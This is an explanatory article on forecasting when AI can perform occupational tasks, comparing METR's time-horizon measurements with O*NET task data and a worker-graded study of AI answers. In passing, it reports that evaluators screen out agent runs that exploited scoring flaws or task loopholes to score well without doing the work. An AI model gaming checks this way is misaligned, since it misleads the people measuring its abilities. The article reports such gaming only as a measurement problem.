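# Forecasting when AI can do occupational tasks from the length of tasks it completes

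## How AI task horizons and occupational task lists are built

Task-length forecasting estimates when artificial intelligence will be able to do the tasks that make up people's jobs. It combines AI evaluations with data on occupations. In the evaluations, researchers measure how long a task, in human working time, an AI system can complete at a given success rate, and that length has been doubling every few months. The occupational data come from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into nearly 19,000 short task descriptions. A forecaster who knows how long each of those tasks takes a person can, in principle, compare that time with the AI trend to estimate when AI will be able to do the task.

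AI evaluators developed task horizons to track capabilities that might become dangerous, and economists use the occupational database to study how technology changes work. Neither was designed to forecast when AI can do occupational tasks, so it matters exactly what each one records.

### The time horizon

The AI measurement is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a statistical model predicts an AI agent will complete at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%. An AI agent here means a language model joined to a program that lets it run commands, see the results and carry on until it submits an answer. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses human working time to put weak models from 2019 and strong models from 2025 on a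 common scale. Ordinary benchmarks don't provide one, because new models quickly reach the top of each benchmark and a score on one is a poor guide to a score on another.

METR pays skilled professionals, whom it calls baseliners, to do each task while being timed, generally with the same instructions and tools that the AI agents will get. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs 16 minutes and another 64, the task counts as 32 minutes long (the square root of 16 × 64), where an ordinary average would give 40. Kwa and colleagues preferred the geometric mean because it predicted AI success better. Their first round used more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours, and researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that lacked a human time. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, since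 on many of the long ones fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded.

Next, the agents attempt the same tasks, with about eight runs per task in the original paper and six in METR's later practice. A program scores every run, and the evaluators convert the score to a success or failure. Where a task allows partial credit, they set the pass mark at human performance. For a group of eight-hour research problems, for instance, an agent passes if it matches the average score of people who worked on the problem for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

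The last step is to fit a curve, separately for each agent, that gives its chance of success at every task length:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1 and equals one half when x is zero. The fitting procedure chooses h and β to match the agent's record of successes and failures. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope of this success–duration curve, β, determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The reliability threshold is the success rate at which one reads off a horizon.

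Because the formula uses the logarithm of human time, equal ratios of time count as equal increases in difficulty, so going from one minute to two adds as much difficulty as going from one hour to two. Kwa and colleagues adapted the formula from item response theory, a branch of educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together, from the answers alone. They fixed the difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of human time, and estimated only the agent's ability, so the result is in minutes and hours instead of an abstract ability score. The formula leaves out whatever else makes a task hard for an AI, and those factors appear only as scatter around the curve.

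### A worked example

In an invented example, an agent tries each of five tasks ten times. The tasks take people 2, 8, 32, 128 and 512 minutes.

| Human time | Successes in ten tries | Chance on the fitted curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 minutes | 9 | 92% |
| 8 minutes | 8 | 77% |
| 32 minutes | 5 | 50% |
| 128 minutes | 2 | 23% |
| 512 minutes | 1 | 8% |

With logarithms to base 2, so that one unit is one doubling of task length, the best fit has h = 32 minutes and β of about 0.60. The 50% time horizon is therefore 32 minutes. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 0.8. The logistic function reaches 0.8 when its input is ln 4, or about 1.39, and 1.39 divided by 0.60 is roughly 2.3. The 80% horizon is therefore about 2.3 doublings shorter than 32 minutes, or a little over six minutes.

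The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons depends on the slope. An agent with the same 50% horizon but a slope of 1.2 would have an 80% horizon of about 14 minutes. Among the models Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so the first invented agent is fairly typical.

Horizons quickly become hard to estimate at higher success thresholds. At 99%, the curve in the example gives a horizon of about nine seconds, well below the length of the shortest task in the set, so there are no data in that range. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR publishes its measurements, gives much the same reason for stopping at 80%: measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could substantially change the result.

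The 50% in a two-hour horizon is an average over tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely from one two-hour task to another. METR gives the example of an agent running GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

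The hours in an AI's time horizon are the time a person took to do the task, used as a measure of its difficulty. The most common misreading is that they show how long the AI can work on its own. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they write code in one go and have less to look up, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in far less time. An agent that runs all night may still have a horizon of minutes.

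### What the tasks are

Every horizon is measured on a particular set of tasks, and METR's set consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three collections. The 66 shortest tasks are single steps of a programmer's work that take a person between one and thirty seconds. A broader collection called HCAST has tasks that take from one minute to thirty hours, and the third collection has seven machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. In one three-second task, the agent must pick the shell script out of four file names. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, after working out the conversion rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing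 trading strategies run thirty times faster.

All of these tasks are self-contained. The instructions run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, the necessary files are supplied or available online, and a competent outsider can start without knowing a project's history. A program can check the result. This lets researchers time people and score agents on equal terms, but much ordinary work is different. Kwa and colleagues note that none of the tasks involves interacting with other agents, few can be ruined by a single mistake, and the environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it. The features of real work that such tasks lack are usually called messiness.

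METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. This shortage of human times matters more each year because the best models' horizons are moving into the range where such times are scarcest. Those horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and faster in the later part of that period. By May 2026, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with this set. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities that are growing quickly and getting harder to measure.

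### What O*NET records

Occupational task lists cover much more work than the task sets used to measure AI horizons, but they don't record how long each task takes. O*NET divides work into occupations and each occupation into task statements, which are one-line descriptions of recurring activities. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, counted 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks in the version they used.

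The database's task statements differ greatly in scope. Credit analysts "Analyze credit data and financial statements to determine the degree of risk" in lending money, and marketing managers "Compile lists describing product or service offerings." Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) used both statements in *Future of Work with AI Agents* when they asked workers which of their tasks they would like AI to take over. A statement in the entry for creative writers begins "Write fiction or nonfiction prose." Compiling a list of products has a fairly obvious beginning and end, but writing prose could mean an afternoon's article or a novel that takes four years.

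Each O*NET task statement belongs to one occupation, so similar work in two jobs appears as two statements. The *Task Statements* file in release 31.0 has 18,838 rows and classifies most of them as core or supplemental. A task is core if at least 67% of the surveyed workers consider it relevant to their job and its mean importance is at least 3. Supplemental tasks miss one or both of these thresholds.

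Those figures come from a companion file, O*NET's *Task Ratings*, which covers 911 occupations and has scales for importance, relevance and frequency. Workers rate importance from 1 to 5. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the questionnaire lets workers decide what importance means.

Workers rate how often they do a task by choosing one of seven bins, which O*NET's *Task Categories* lists as "Yearly or less," "More than yearly," "More than monthly," "More than weekly," "Daily," "Several times daily" and "Hourly or more." The ratings file gives the percentage of workers who chose each bin. The bins are coarse, but they distinguish tasks done throughout the week from tasks done once a year.

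These files don't record how long tasks take. They give the sample size, standard error, confidence bounds, date and source for each rating, but the ratings can't substitute for durations. Barbers rate both cutting hair and sterilizing their instruments as highly important, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observe that cutting hair surely takes up far more of the day. Frequency ratings have a similar problem, since answering a phone call and analyzing a set of data may be equally common but differ enormously in length. At most, the frequency bins limit how long some tasks could take. A task that someone does every hour can hardly take longer than an hour, whereas a task done once a year might take ten minutes or three weeks. Anyone who wants durations has to get them elsewhere, for example by surveying workers or asking a language model for estimates.

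A task statement also has no duration. Only a task instance does, because it is one occasion of doing what the statement describes, with a start and an end. In an example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, "Write fiction or nonfiction prose" is a writer's task, and writing the third chapter of a particular novel is an instance of it. METR times its baseliners on instances, whereas the Department of Labor collects task statements.

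### Joining the two

To connect time horizons to occupational task lists, a forecaster has to choose a typical instance of each task statement, estimate how long it takes a worker, and compare that length with the time horizon. Suppose an instance takes a worker four hours, the best agents have a 50% horizon of one hour, and the horizon doubles every six months. The 50% horizon will reach four hours after two doublings, or one year. If the job requires 80% reliability, and the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, the wait is a little over two years. The arithmetic is simple, but it is uncertain whether the time a task takes a person predicts when an AI will be able to do it as part of a job.

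One view is that the length of tasks AI completes can be used to put rough dates on when it will do occupational tasks. Another is that AI improves on short and long tasks alike, in which case a task's length is little help in predicting when AI will be able to do it. Others object that horizons measured on software tasks are a poor guide to jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts built on these horizons greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks AI can accomplish. The disagreement is about how long occupational tasks take, what counts as one task, whose working time sets its length, and how reliable an AI must be. It is also about whether the trend carries over from software to other work, how far ahead it can be extended, and whether length measures difficulty at all. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity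 of AI time horizons*, found that length does not measure difficulty for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes.

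## The case for dating automation by task length

The case for dating automation by task length rests on exponential growth since 2019 in the length of tasks the best AI models can complete. Forecasters who trust the method expect it to exceed that of most work tasks within a few years. They accept that each date is rough, but argue that because AI's task length doubles every few months, even a large mistake about how long a work task takes shifts the date by only a year or two.

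### How fast the horizon has grown

When Kwa and colleagues published their first results in March 2025, the best model had a 50% time horizon of about an hour. A later version of their paper adds OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates gives a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, which is a little more than threefold growth per year.

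Kwa and colleagues are more confident in this rate than in any one model's horizon. A task set with many tasks that are easy for AI raises every model's horizon together and has little effect on the slope of the line. The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), later allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including tasks that some or all of the people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

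The length of tasks AI can complete has grown faster in recent years. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days during 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August, compared with 210 days historically. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for much faster progress, which might have brought an eight-hour horizon by August, but the newly released GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours.

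In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the earlier estimates. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and revised the definition, the estimated human time, or both for 53 others. The tasks it removed or revised generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let an agent score well without doing the work. METR also moved its tests to different software, which had only a small effect on the results. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models and compared the trends.

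| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Released since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Released since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row could change little because METR kept the old estimates for models released before 2023. In the other two rows, growth looks about 20% faster on the revised tasks. The horizon estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The choice of tasks therefore affects the doubling time as well as the horizons, though the choice of starting year affects the doubling time much more.

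Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 led the revised list with a horizon of 320 minutes. Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally, because so few long tasks had measured human times.

METR then added much longer tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

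The 27-hour figure doesn't cover the open-ended tasks that METR added in the same update. One of these tasks was to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful. Even so, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas a year earlier it had placed every model clearly below it.

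A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means tenfold growth in a year. In January, METR found a shorter doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, but the two figures come from different tasks and models, so comparing them doesn't show whether growth has slowed. As a rough check, the horizon grew from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. If it had kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached only a little over seven hours.

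The same check is unreliable over shorter periods. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 27 hours would imply a doubling time of seven or eight months, but Cotra gives the 12-hour estimate an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and the 27-hour estimate comes from a new set of tasks.

### Why length might work as a common scale

Human working time is an attractive measure partly because people already use it to plan and pay for work. A law firm can't relate a benchmark score of 60% to its workload, but it can at least compare a four-hour horizon with the time its staff spend drafting a contract. The idea of measuring AI this way predates METR's measurements, and Kwa and colleagues credit the AI researcher Richard Ngo with proposing it.

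Task length also puts very old and very new models on one scale, which ordinary benchmarks can't do. For this to work, roughly the same tasks have to be hard for different models, and those have to be the tasks that take people longer. Both were true to a fair degree in METR's data. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete, and the logarithm of the time people took accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rates.

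Compounding errors could plausibly explain this pattern. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The agent will finish a 69-step task about half the time, because 0.99^69 is about 0.5. If its error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5%, it can finish 138 steps half the time. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can complete, so if the error rate halves at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially.

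An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can do better still. Early evidence suggested that newer models were improving at this. Kwa and colleagues reviewed 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and found that the agent kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of them. They found this in only 2 of 32 failed runs by o1, a model released about a year later. o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4, but the tasks it failed were also harder.

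In early 2025, AI models could already answer discrete science and math questions better than many experts, but they had not automated much office work. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, argues that this is because most valuable work doesn't come in well-defined, hour-long pieces. Someone has to figure out what needs doing, coordinate with colleagues, and keep a project going for days or weeks. Even getting a shelf installed means choosing a place and a design, finding a contractor, agreeing on a price, and checking the result.

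On this account, a chatbot makes each worker somewhat more productive, but an AI that can finish a multi-week task could work much like an employee, taking assignments from a human manager. It could contribute to projects that take years even if its horizon were shorter, because a manager can divide them into pieces that take weeks or months. Todd also suspects that the horizon could start to grow faster at some point, because it is hard to name a skill that an AI would need for a multi-year task but not for a multi-month one.

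AI does worse on messier tasks and when people require a higher success rate, but METR found similar rates of improvement in both cases, so Todd treats these weaknesses as delays of perhaps a couple of years. A more serious worry is that the horizon could level off if the training method stops working beyond some task length. Companies improve agents through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for success, and it is much harder to set up a good reward for a month of loosely defined work than for an hour of programming. Todd still thought the trend would more likely than not last until 2028, mainly because investment in computing power and research looked set to keep rising until then.

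### From a task's length to a date

The forecast itself takes one line:

date = today + D × log₂(L / H)

L is the time the task takes a person, H is the current time horizon, and D is the doubling time. The horizon has to grow by a factor of L/H, which takes log₂(L/H) doublings. "Today" should be the date to which H applies.

To get from 27 hours to a task of 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 5.9, which is 2.57 doublings. That takes about 9 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and about 18 if it doubles every 7. The following dates all start from the 27-hour horizon reported in November 2026.

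| Length of task | Doublings needed | Date if D = 3.6 months | Date if D = 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 hours (one week) | 0.57 | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| 160 hours (about a month) | 2.57 | August 2027 | May 2028 |
| 1,000 hours (about six months) | 5.21 | June 2028 | December 2029 |

These are the dates when the 50% horizon would reach each length on tasks like METR's. For a task shorter than 27 hours, the logarithm is negative, so the date is in the past.

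If one forecaster thinks a task takes L hours and another thinks it takes k times as long, their forecast dates differ by D × log₂(k), however long the task is. The second forecaster's wait is D × log₂(kL / H), which equals the first forecaster's wait, D × log₂(L / H), plus D × log₂(k). Dividing H by k has the same effect, so the rule also covers disagreements about the present horizon.

| Size of disagreement (k) | Shift if D = 3.6 months | Shift if D = 7 months |
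| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 5 times | 8 months | 16 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 23 months |
| 100 times | 24 months | 47 months |

The strongest argument for the method is that forecasters don't need precise task lengths to get useful dates. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people's working times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would move a forecast by only about four months at the faster doubling time and eight at the slower one. Reports of the November update contain a smaller discrepancy. Faisal repeats a description of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship line, as able to finish about a work week's worth of work. If that means 40 hours, it is 1.5 times the 27-hour figure, a difference of two months at the faster doubling time.

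Errors in the doubling time, by contrast, multiply the whole wait. Changing the doubling time from 3.6 to seven months adds two months to the forecast for a one-week task and 18 months to the forecast for a six-month task. The choice of doubling time therefore matters little for tasks close to the present horizon, but for much longer tasks it can matter more than a tenfold error in the task length.

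The formula also assumes that every doubling of task length takes the same amount of time. This was only partly true in METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Dating the O*NET list

In 2025 a team at a hackathon on the economics of transformative AI applied this approach to occupational tasks across the US economy. The team wanted to know how much AI systems' lack of "sequential coherence", the ability to perform consistently over a long series of steps, was holding back automation. One of their examples was teaching an economics course. An AI might prepare slides and answer factual questions well but be unable to plan a semester, notice that students were confused, and adjust later lectures.

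Two tests provide some evidence that AI models have trouble with long sequences even when every step is easy. In a test by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, models had to track marbles moving between jars. GPT-4o managed 50 to 70 moves, and o1 struggled with 250. In Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an AI runs a vending machine business, agents sent fewer emails to suppliers and restocked less often after about 120 simulated days, though the individual jobs had not become harder.

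Nobody has counted the steps in every occupational task, so the team used human working time as a substitute. They took the O*NET tasks that an existing classification listed as possible to do remotely, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to estimate a lower and an upper bound on how long each would take a person, excluding time spent waiting. They also estimated a hundred tasks by hand, using data where they could find it, and adjusted the choice of model and the wording of the prompt until the two sets of estimates were reasonably close.

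About 80% of the tasks took eight hours or less. Few took more than a week, and a handful took more than six months. Half took between two and twenty hours. Three quarters took at most one day by their lower bounds and at most six days by their upper bounds. For 90% of the tasks, the upper bound was no more than ten times the lower bound. By the rule above, using one bound instead of the other therefore changes most of the dates by less than two years at a seven-month doubling time.

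The team then compared these lengths with METR's 50% horizon, assuming that it would keep doubling every seven months. They concluded that if coherence were the only obstacle, less than 20% of the tasks would remain out of reach by 2028, and almost none by 2030. They give two inconsistent figures for the share of tasks within reach in 2026, nearly 20% and more than 60%. Timing may explain part of the difference, since doubling every seven months would take the horizon from under three hours to about eight during 2026.

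They also looked at the five groups of occupations with the most remote work. In all but architecture and engineering, about 80% of tasks took eight hours or less, and they valued automating 80% of the tasks in these groups at $3.72 trillion. They called this a simplification, and it is a large one because O*NET doesn't record how much of an occupation's value each task produces.

The result surprised the team, who had expected coherence to remain a barrier for longer. They didn't conclude that AI would take over the work on these dates, since weaknesses in memory, knowledge of context, learning on the job and cooperation might hold it back for longer, and AI can fail at short tasks while completing much longer ones. Length is also a poor guide to the number of steps when a task is long only because each step is slow. METR's horizons came from programming tasks, where the team thought AI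 might be unusually strong. A language model estimated the task lengths, and its estimates varied more when the task description was vague.

One of their examples also seems to mix calendar time with working time. They say the task of conducting research and publishing the findings takes from 40 hours to one year, and describe this as a 216-fold difference. That counts a year as 8,640 hours, or 360 days of 24 hours. A full-time worker works about 2,000 hours a year, which would make the difference about 50-fold. If other long tasks were measured the same way, their estimated lengths would be about four times too long, and their forecast dates up to 15 months too late on the seven-month trend. This would not affect the many tasks measured in hours.

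The horizon has grown faster than the study assumed. Starting from one hour in March 2025 and doubling every seven months, it would have reached eight hours in December 2026. Opus 4.6 had passed eight hours by early March 2026, about nine months ahead. On the same assumptions, the horizon would reach a 40-hour week in April 2028. From its November 2026 level of 27 hours, it would reach 40 hours in early 2027 at either doubling time. The forecast by Kwa and colleagues also looks slow. They extrapolated that the horizon would reach one month, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 27 hours, even a seven-month doubling time gives about June 2028.

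More recent forecasts have done better at predicting the horizon. In January 2026 Cotra expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of it staying below about 15 hours and the same chance of it exceeding about 40. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to the original forecast, though METR measured it on different tasks. Cotra's forecast was for software work and didn't extend to occupations.

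The eight-hour horizon arrived early, but that confirms only half of the hackathon team's forecast. If their task lengths are right and length is what matters, an AI agent should have been able to do about 80% of remote work tasks, at least half the time, since early 2026. A horizon measured on software tasks can't show whether this is true. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, raised the same problem when the horizon was only an hour. Most emails take less than an hour to write, but billions of people were still writing their own. Epoch AI thought people might be underusing the AI they had, but that this could explain only part of the gap.

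## The case that AI improves on short and long tasks alike

Researchers at MIT FutureTech, a group that studies the economics of AI, asked workers to grade AI's answers to tasks from their own occupations. The AI often failed at tasks that take people five minutes and often did well enough on tasks that take them a week. If length decided which tasks AI can do, AI would by now rarely fail at the short ones. The researchers concluded that AI is improving on short and long tasks together, which would make a task's length a weak guide to when AI will be able to do it.

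### Crashing waves and rising tides

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two ways AI could take over work. In a crashing wave, AI goes from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding, and the people who do those tasks get little warning. In a rising tide, AI gets somewhat better every year at tasks of every length. In *How will AI automation hit*, Murray quotes Mertens comparing this gradual improvement to standing on a beach and seeing "the water rising around everyone, step by step," instead of a wave that knocks a few people over.

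Both patterns fit the logistic formula that METR uses, but with different slopes. Suppose two AI systems each have a 50% time horizon of one hour that then grows to ten hours. One has a steep success–duration curve, typical of the agents METR has tested, and the other has the flat curve that Mertens and colleagues measured.

| Length of task | Steep curve, before | Steep curve, after | Flat curve, before | Flat curve, after |
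| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 minutes | 88% | 98% | 57% | 63% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 88% | 50% | 57% |
| 10 hours | 12% | 50% | 43% | 50% |
| 100 hours | 2% | 12% | 37% | 43% |

On the steep curve, success on one-hour and ten-hour tasks rises by 38 percentage points, while success on six-minute tasks was already high and most attempts at 100-hour tasks still fail. On the flat curve, success rises by between six and seven points at every length.

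Compounding errors would produce a steep curve if longer tasks had many more steps that all had to go right. Mertens and colleagues describe a version of this idea that can also produce a flat curve. They assume that the number of critical steps in a task grows in proportion to T^γ, where T is the task's length. They also assume that the logarithm of the number of steps a model completes before its first fatal mistake follows a logistic distribution with spread s. The slope of the success–duration curve is then γ/s. The curve is flat if long tasks have few more critical steps than short ones (a small γ), or if the number of steps a model completes varies a great deal for reasons unrelated to length (a large s). They offer this as one possible explanation of the slope, and their results don't depend on it.

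### How workers graded the answers

The researchers began with 18,786 O*NET task statements and had GPT-4 judge whether a text-only language model could cut the time a worker spends on each task by more than 10%. GPT-4 kept 11,768 of them, or 63%. This removed most physical work but kept many tasks that only partly involve writing.

GPT-5 then wrote six task instances for each remaining statement, each a scenario of up to about 150 words. It also checked that each scenario covered a meaningful part of the original task, needed only a written answer, and included all necessary information. The July 2026 version of the study covers 12,078 instances of 6,648 tasks.

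In one five-minute instance, a restaurant's payment system has failed and a server has to write three separate checks for a table of five, with half-price appetizers, two tax rates and a gift card. A 30-minute instance is to write a plan to help a student with dyslexia revise an essay. A four-hour instance is to prepare a status presentation for a software project running three weeks late. A week-long instance is to design a nine-month program that prepares promising employees of a manufacturing firm for leadership, on a budget of $150,000.

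Five language models from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered each instance. The pool ranged from small models that anyone can download to GPT-5. The instructions limited answers to 700 words. A person with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated all five answers. The researchers recruited these raters through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants, and didn't tell them that AI had written the answers.

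Raters also confirmed that the scenario was realistic and reported how long the task would take a person. Half the ratings were for tasks of 2 hours and 45 minutes or less, and a tenth were for tasks of at least 25 hours. The researchers threw out and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, because raters had failed attention checks, contradicted themselves, given implausible times or rated everything alike. The final dataset had 60,845 ratings.

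Each rating predicts how a manager would judge the answer, on a scale from 1 to 9:

| Score | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| 1–3 | Needs substantial or complete rework |
| 4–6 | Useful after editing |
| 7 | Usable without edits, and just meets the minimum |
| 8 | Usable without edits, and as good as an average worker's |
| 9 | Usable without edits, and better than an average worker's |

The researchers count a score of 7 or more as a success because an answer that good could replace the worker's own. Some failures were quite simple. In the restaurant task, two checks split a $12 plate of calamari at half price, so each should include $3, but one model put $6 on each. Another model, asked to plan a training session on a new login system, mostly turned the requirements into headings and wrote little under them.

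### Success falls slowly as tasks get longer

Across all models and tasks, 60% of the answers were at least minimally sufficient, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Making a task ten times longer lowered the chance of a sufficient answer by only about 6.6 percentage points from the 60% average. The fitted curves give these success rates at four lengths:

| Human time | Sufficient or better | Average quality or better | Better than average |
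| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 70% | 60% | 34% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 53% | 29% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 47% | 25% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 42% | 23% |

AI's chance of giving a sufficient answer is only 17 percentage points lower on a 40-hour task than on a five-minute one, although the task is 480 times as long. The curve relating success to task length was even flatter when Mertens and colleagues compared tasks within the same occupation. With few exceptions, the curves for individual models were no steeper than the curve for all models combined. METR's curves are much steeper, and Mertens and colleagues think this is most likely because METR uses more clear-cut programming and research problems.

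The sample includes old and new models of many sizes, so the researchers could separate the effect of a model's age from that of its size. Models from 2025 beat those from 2023 and 2024 by about 8 points on five-minute tasks and 9 points on 40-hour tasks, according to the fitted curves. Models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) beat smaller ones by about 10 points on five-minute tasks but less than 6 on 40-hour tasks. The researchers suggest that longer tasks may require extra training in combining smaller pieces of work, which size alone doesn't provide.

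The results varied by job family, O*NET's broad grouping of occupations. The last column of the table below, which covers a selection of job families, shows how far the success rate would fall from 60% if a task were ten times longer.

| Job family | Ratings | Success rate | Average task length | Fall for a tenfold longer task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 920 | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | No significant fall |
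| Personal care and service | 1,770 | 65.5% | 2.9 hours | 10 points |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 5,235 | 64.9% | 3.8 hours | No significant fall |
| Office and administrative support | 5,680 | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | 3 points |
| Management | 6,510 | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | 7 points |
| Computer and mathematical | 5,755 | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | 7 points |
| Legal | 600 | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | No significant fall |

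The high figure for installation and repair covers the written side of those jobs, since the survey left out purely physical tasks. In half of the 22 job families, the researchers found no statistically significant relationship between task length and success, but this doesn't show that length is unimportant in all of them. Legal work had only 600 ratings, and its estimate is so uncertain that the true slope could be as steep as the average for all jobs. The sample for healthcare practitioners is large enough to rule that out, so length does seem to matter less there.

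An earlier version supports this caution. In April 2026, when Mertens and colleagues had about 17,000 ratings of some 3,000 tasks, only about a quarter of the job families had a significant slope. With more than three times the data, that share rose to half, and the estimate for personal care, which had been by far the steepest, fell by more than half. The slope across all jobs hardly changed, so the main result held up well.

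### What a flat curve does to a forecast

The researchers also followed the best models available in each quarter. The models' success rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. At a fixed success rate, the length of task they could do doubled every 2.7 months, compared with 3.8 months in the April version. When success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, even a small rise in those rates produces a short doubling time. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

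To project these rates forward, they assume that the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) will keep rising at a constant rate, which they estimate at 0.41 per year. A task that the best models completed 60% of the time in mid-2024 would reach 69% in mid-2025, 77% in mid-2026 and about 95% in mid-2030. The yearly gain shrinks as the success rate approaches 100%, from nine percentage points in the first year to between two and three in the last.

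On this projection, the best models would give a sufficient answer to most of the study's tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030, depending on task length. They would match an average worker 85–96% of the time and do better than one 78–91% of the time. The April version projected sufficient answers 80–95% of the time by 2029. Near-perfect success at average-worker quality might come by 2035, though the researchers consider that date much less certain.

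The projection extends six quarters of data by more than four years. Mertens and colleagues call it an upper bound because computing power may become too expensive to keep scaling up and progress in hardware and algorithms may slow. The projection is an upper bound only if progress doesn't speed up. It also assumes that the curve keeps its slope and shape. The researchers got similar results with another common formula, but METR has pointed out that a logistic curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately, which is also a problem here. The models in the survey mostly succeeded between 44% and 67% of the time at the start of the period, so a forecast of 97% relies on the top of the curve, where there was little data.

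With these estimates, we can also compare how length and reliability affect a forecast date. For the following waits, we assume that each study's trend continues. The steep curve is again typical of METR's agents.

| Change | Flat curve | Steep curve, horizon doubling every 3.6 months | Steep curve, horizon doubling every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The task is ten times longer | 9 months | 12 months | 23 months |
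| The job requires 90% success instead of 80% | 24 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| AI goes from 10% to 90% success on one task | 128 months | 26 months | 51 months |

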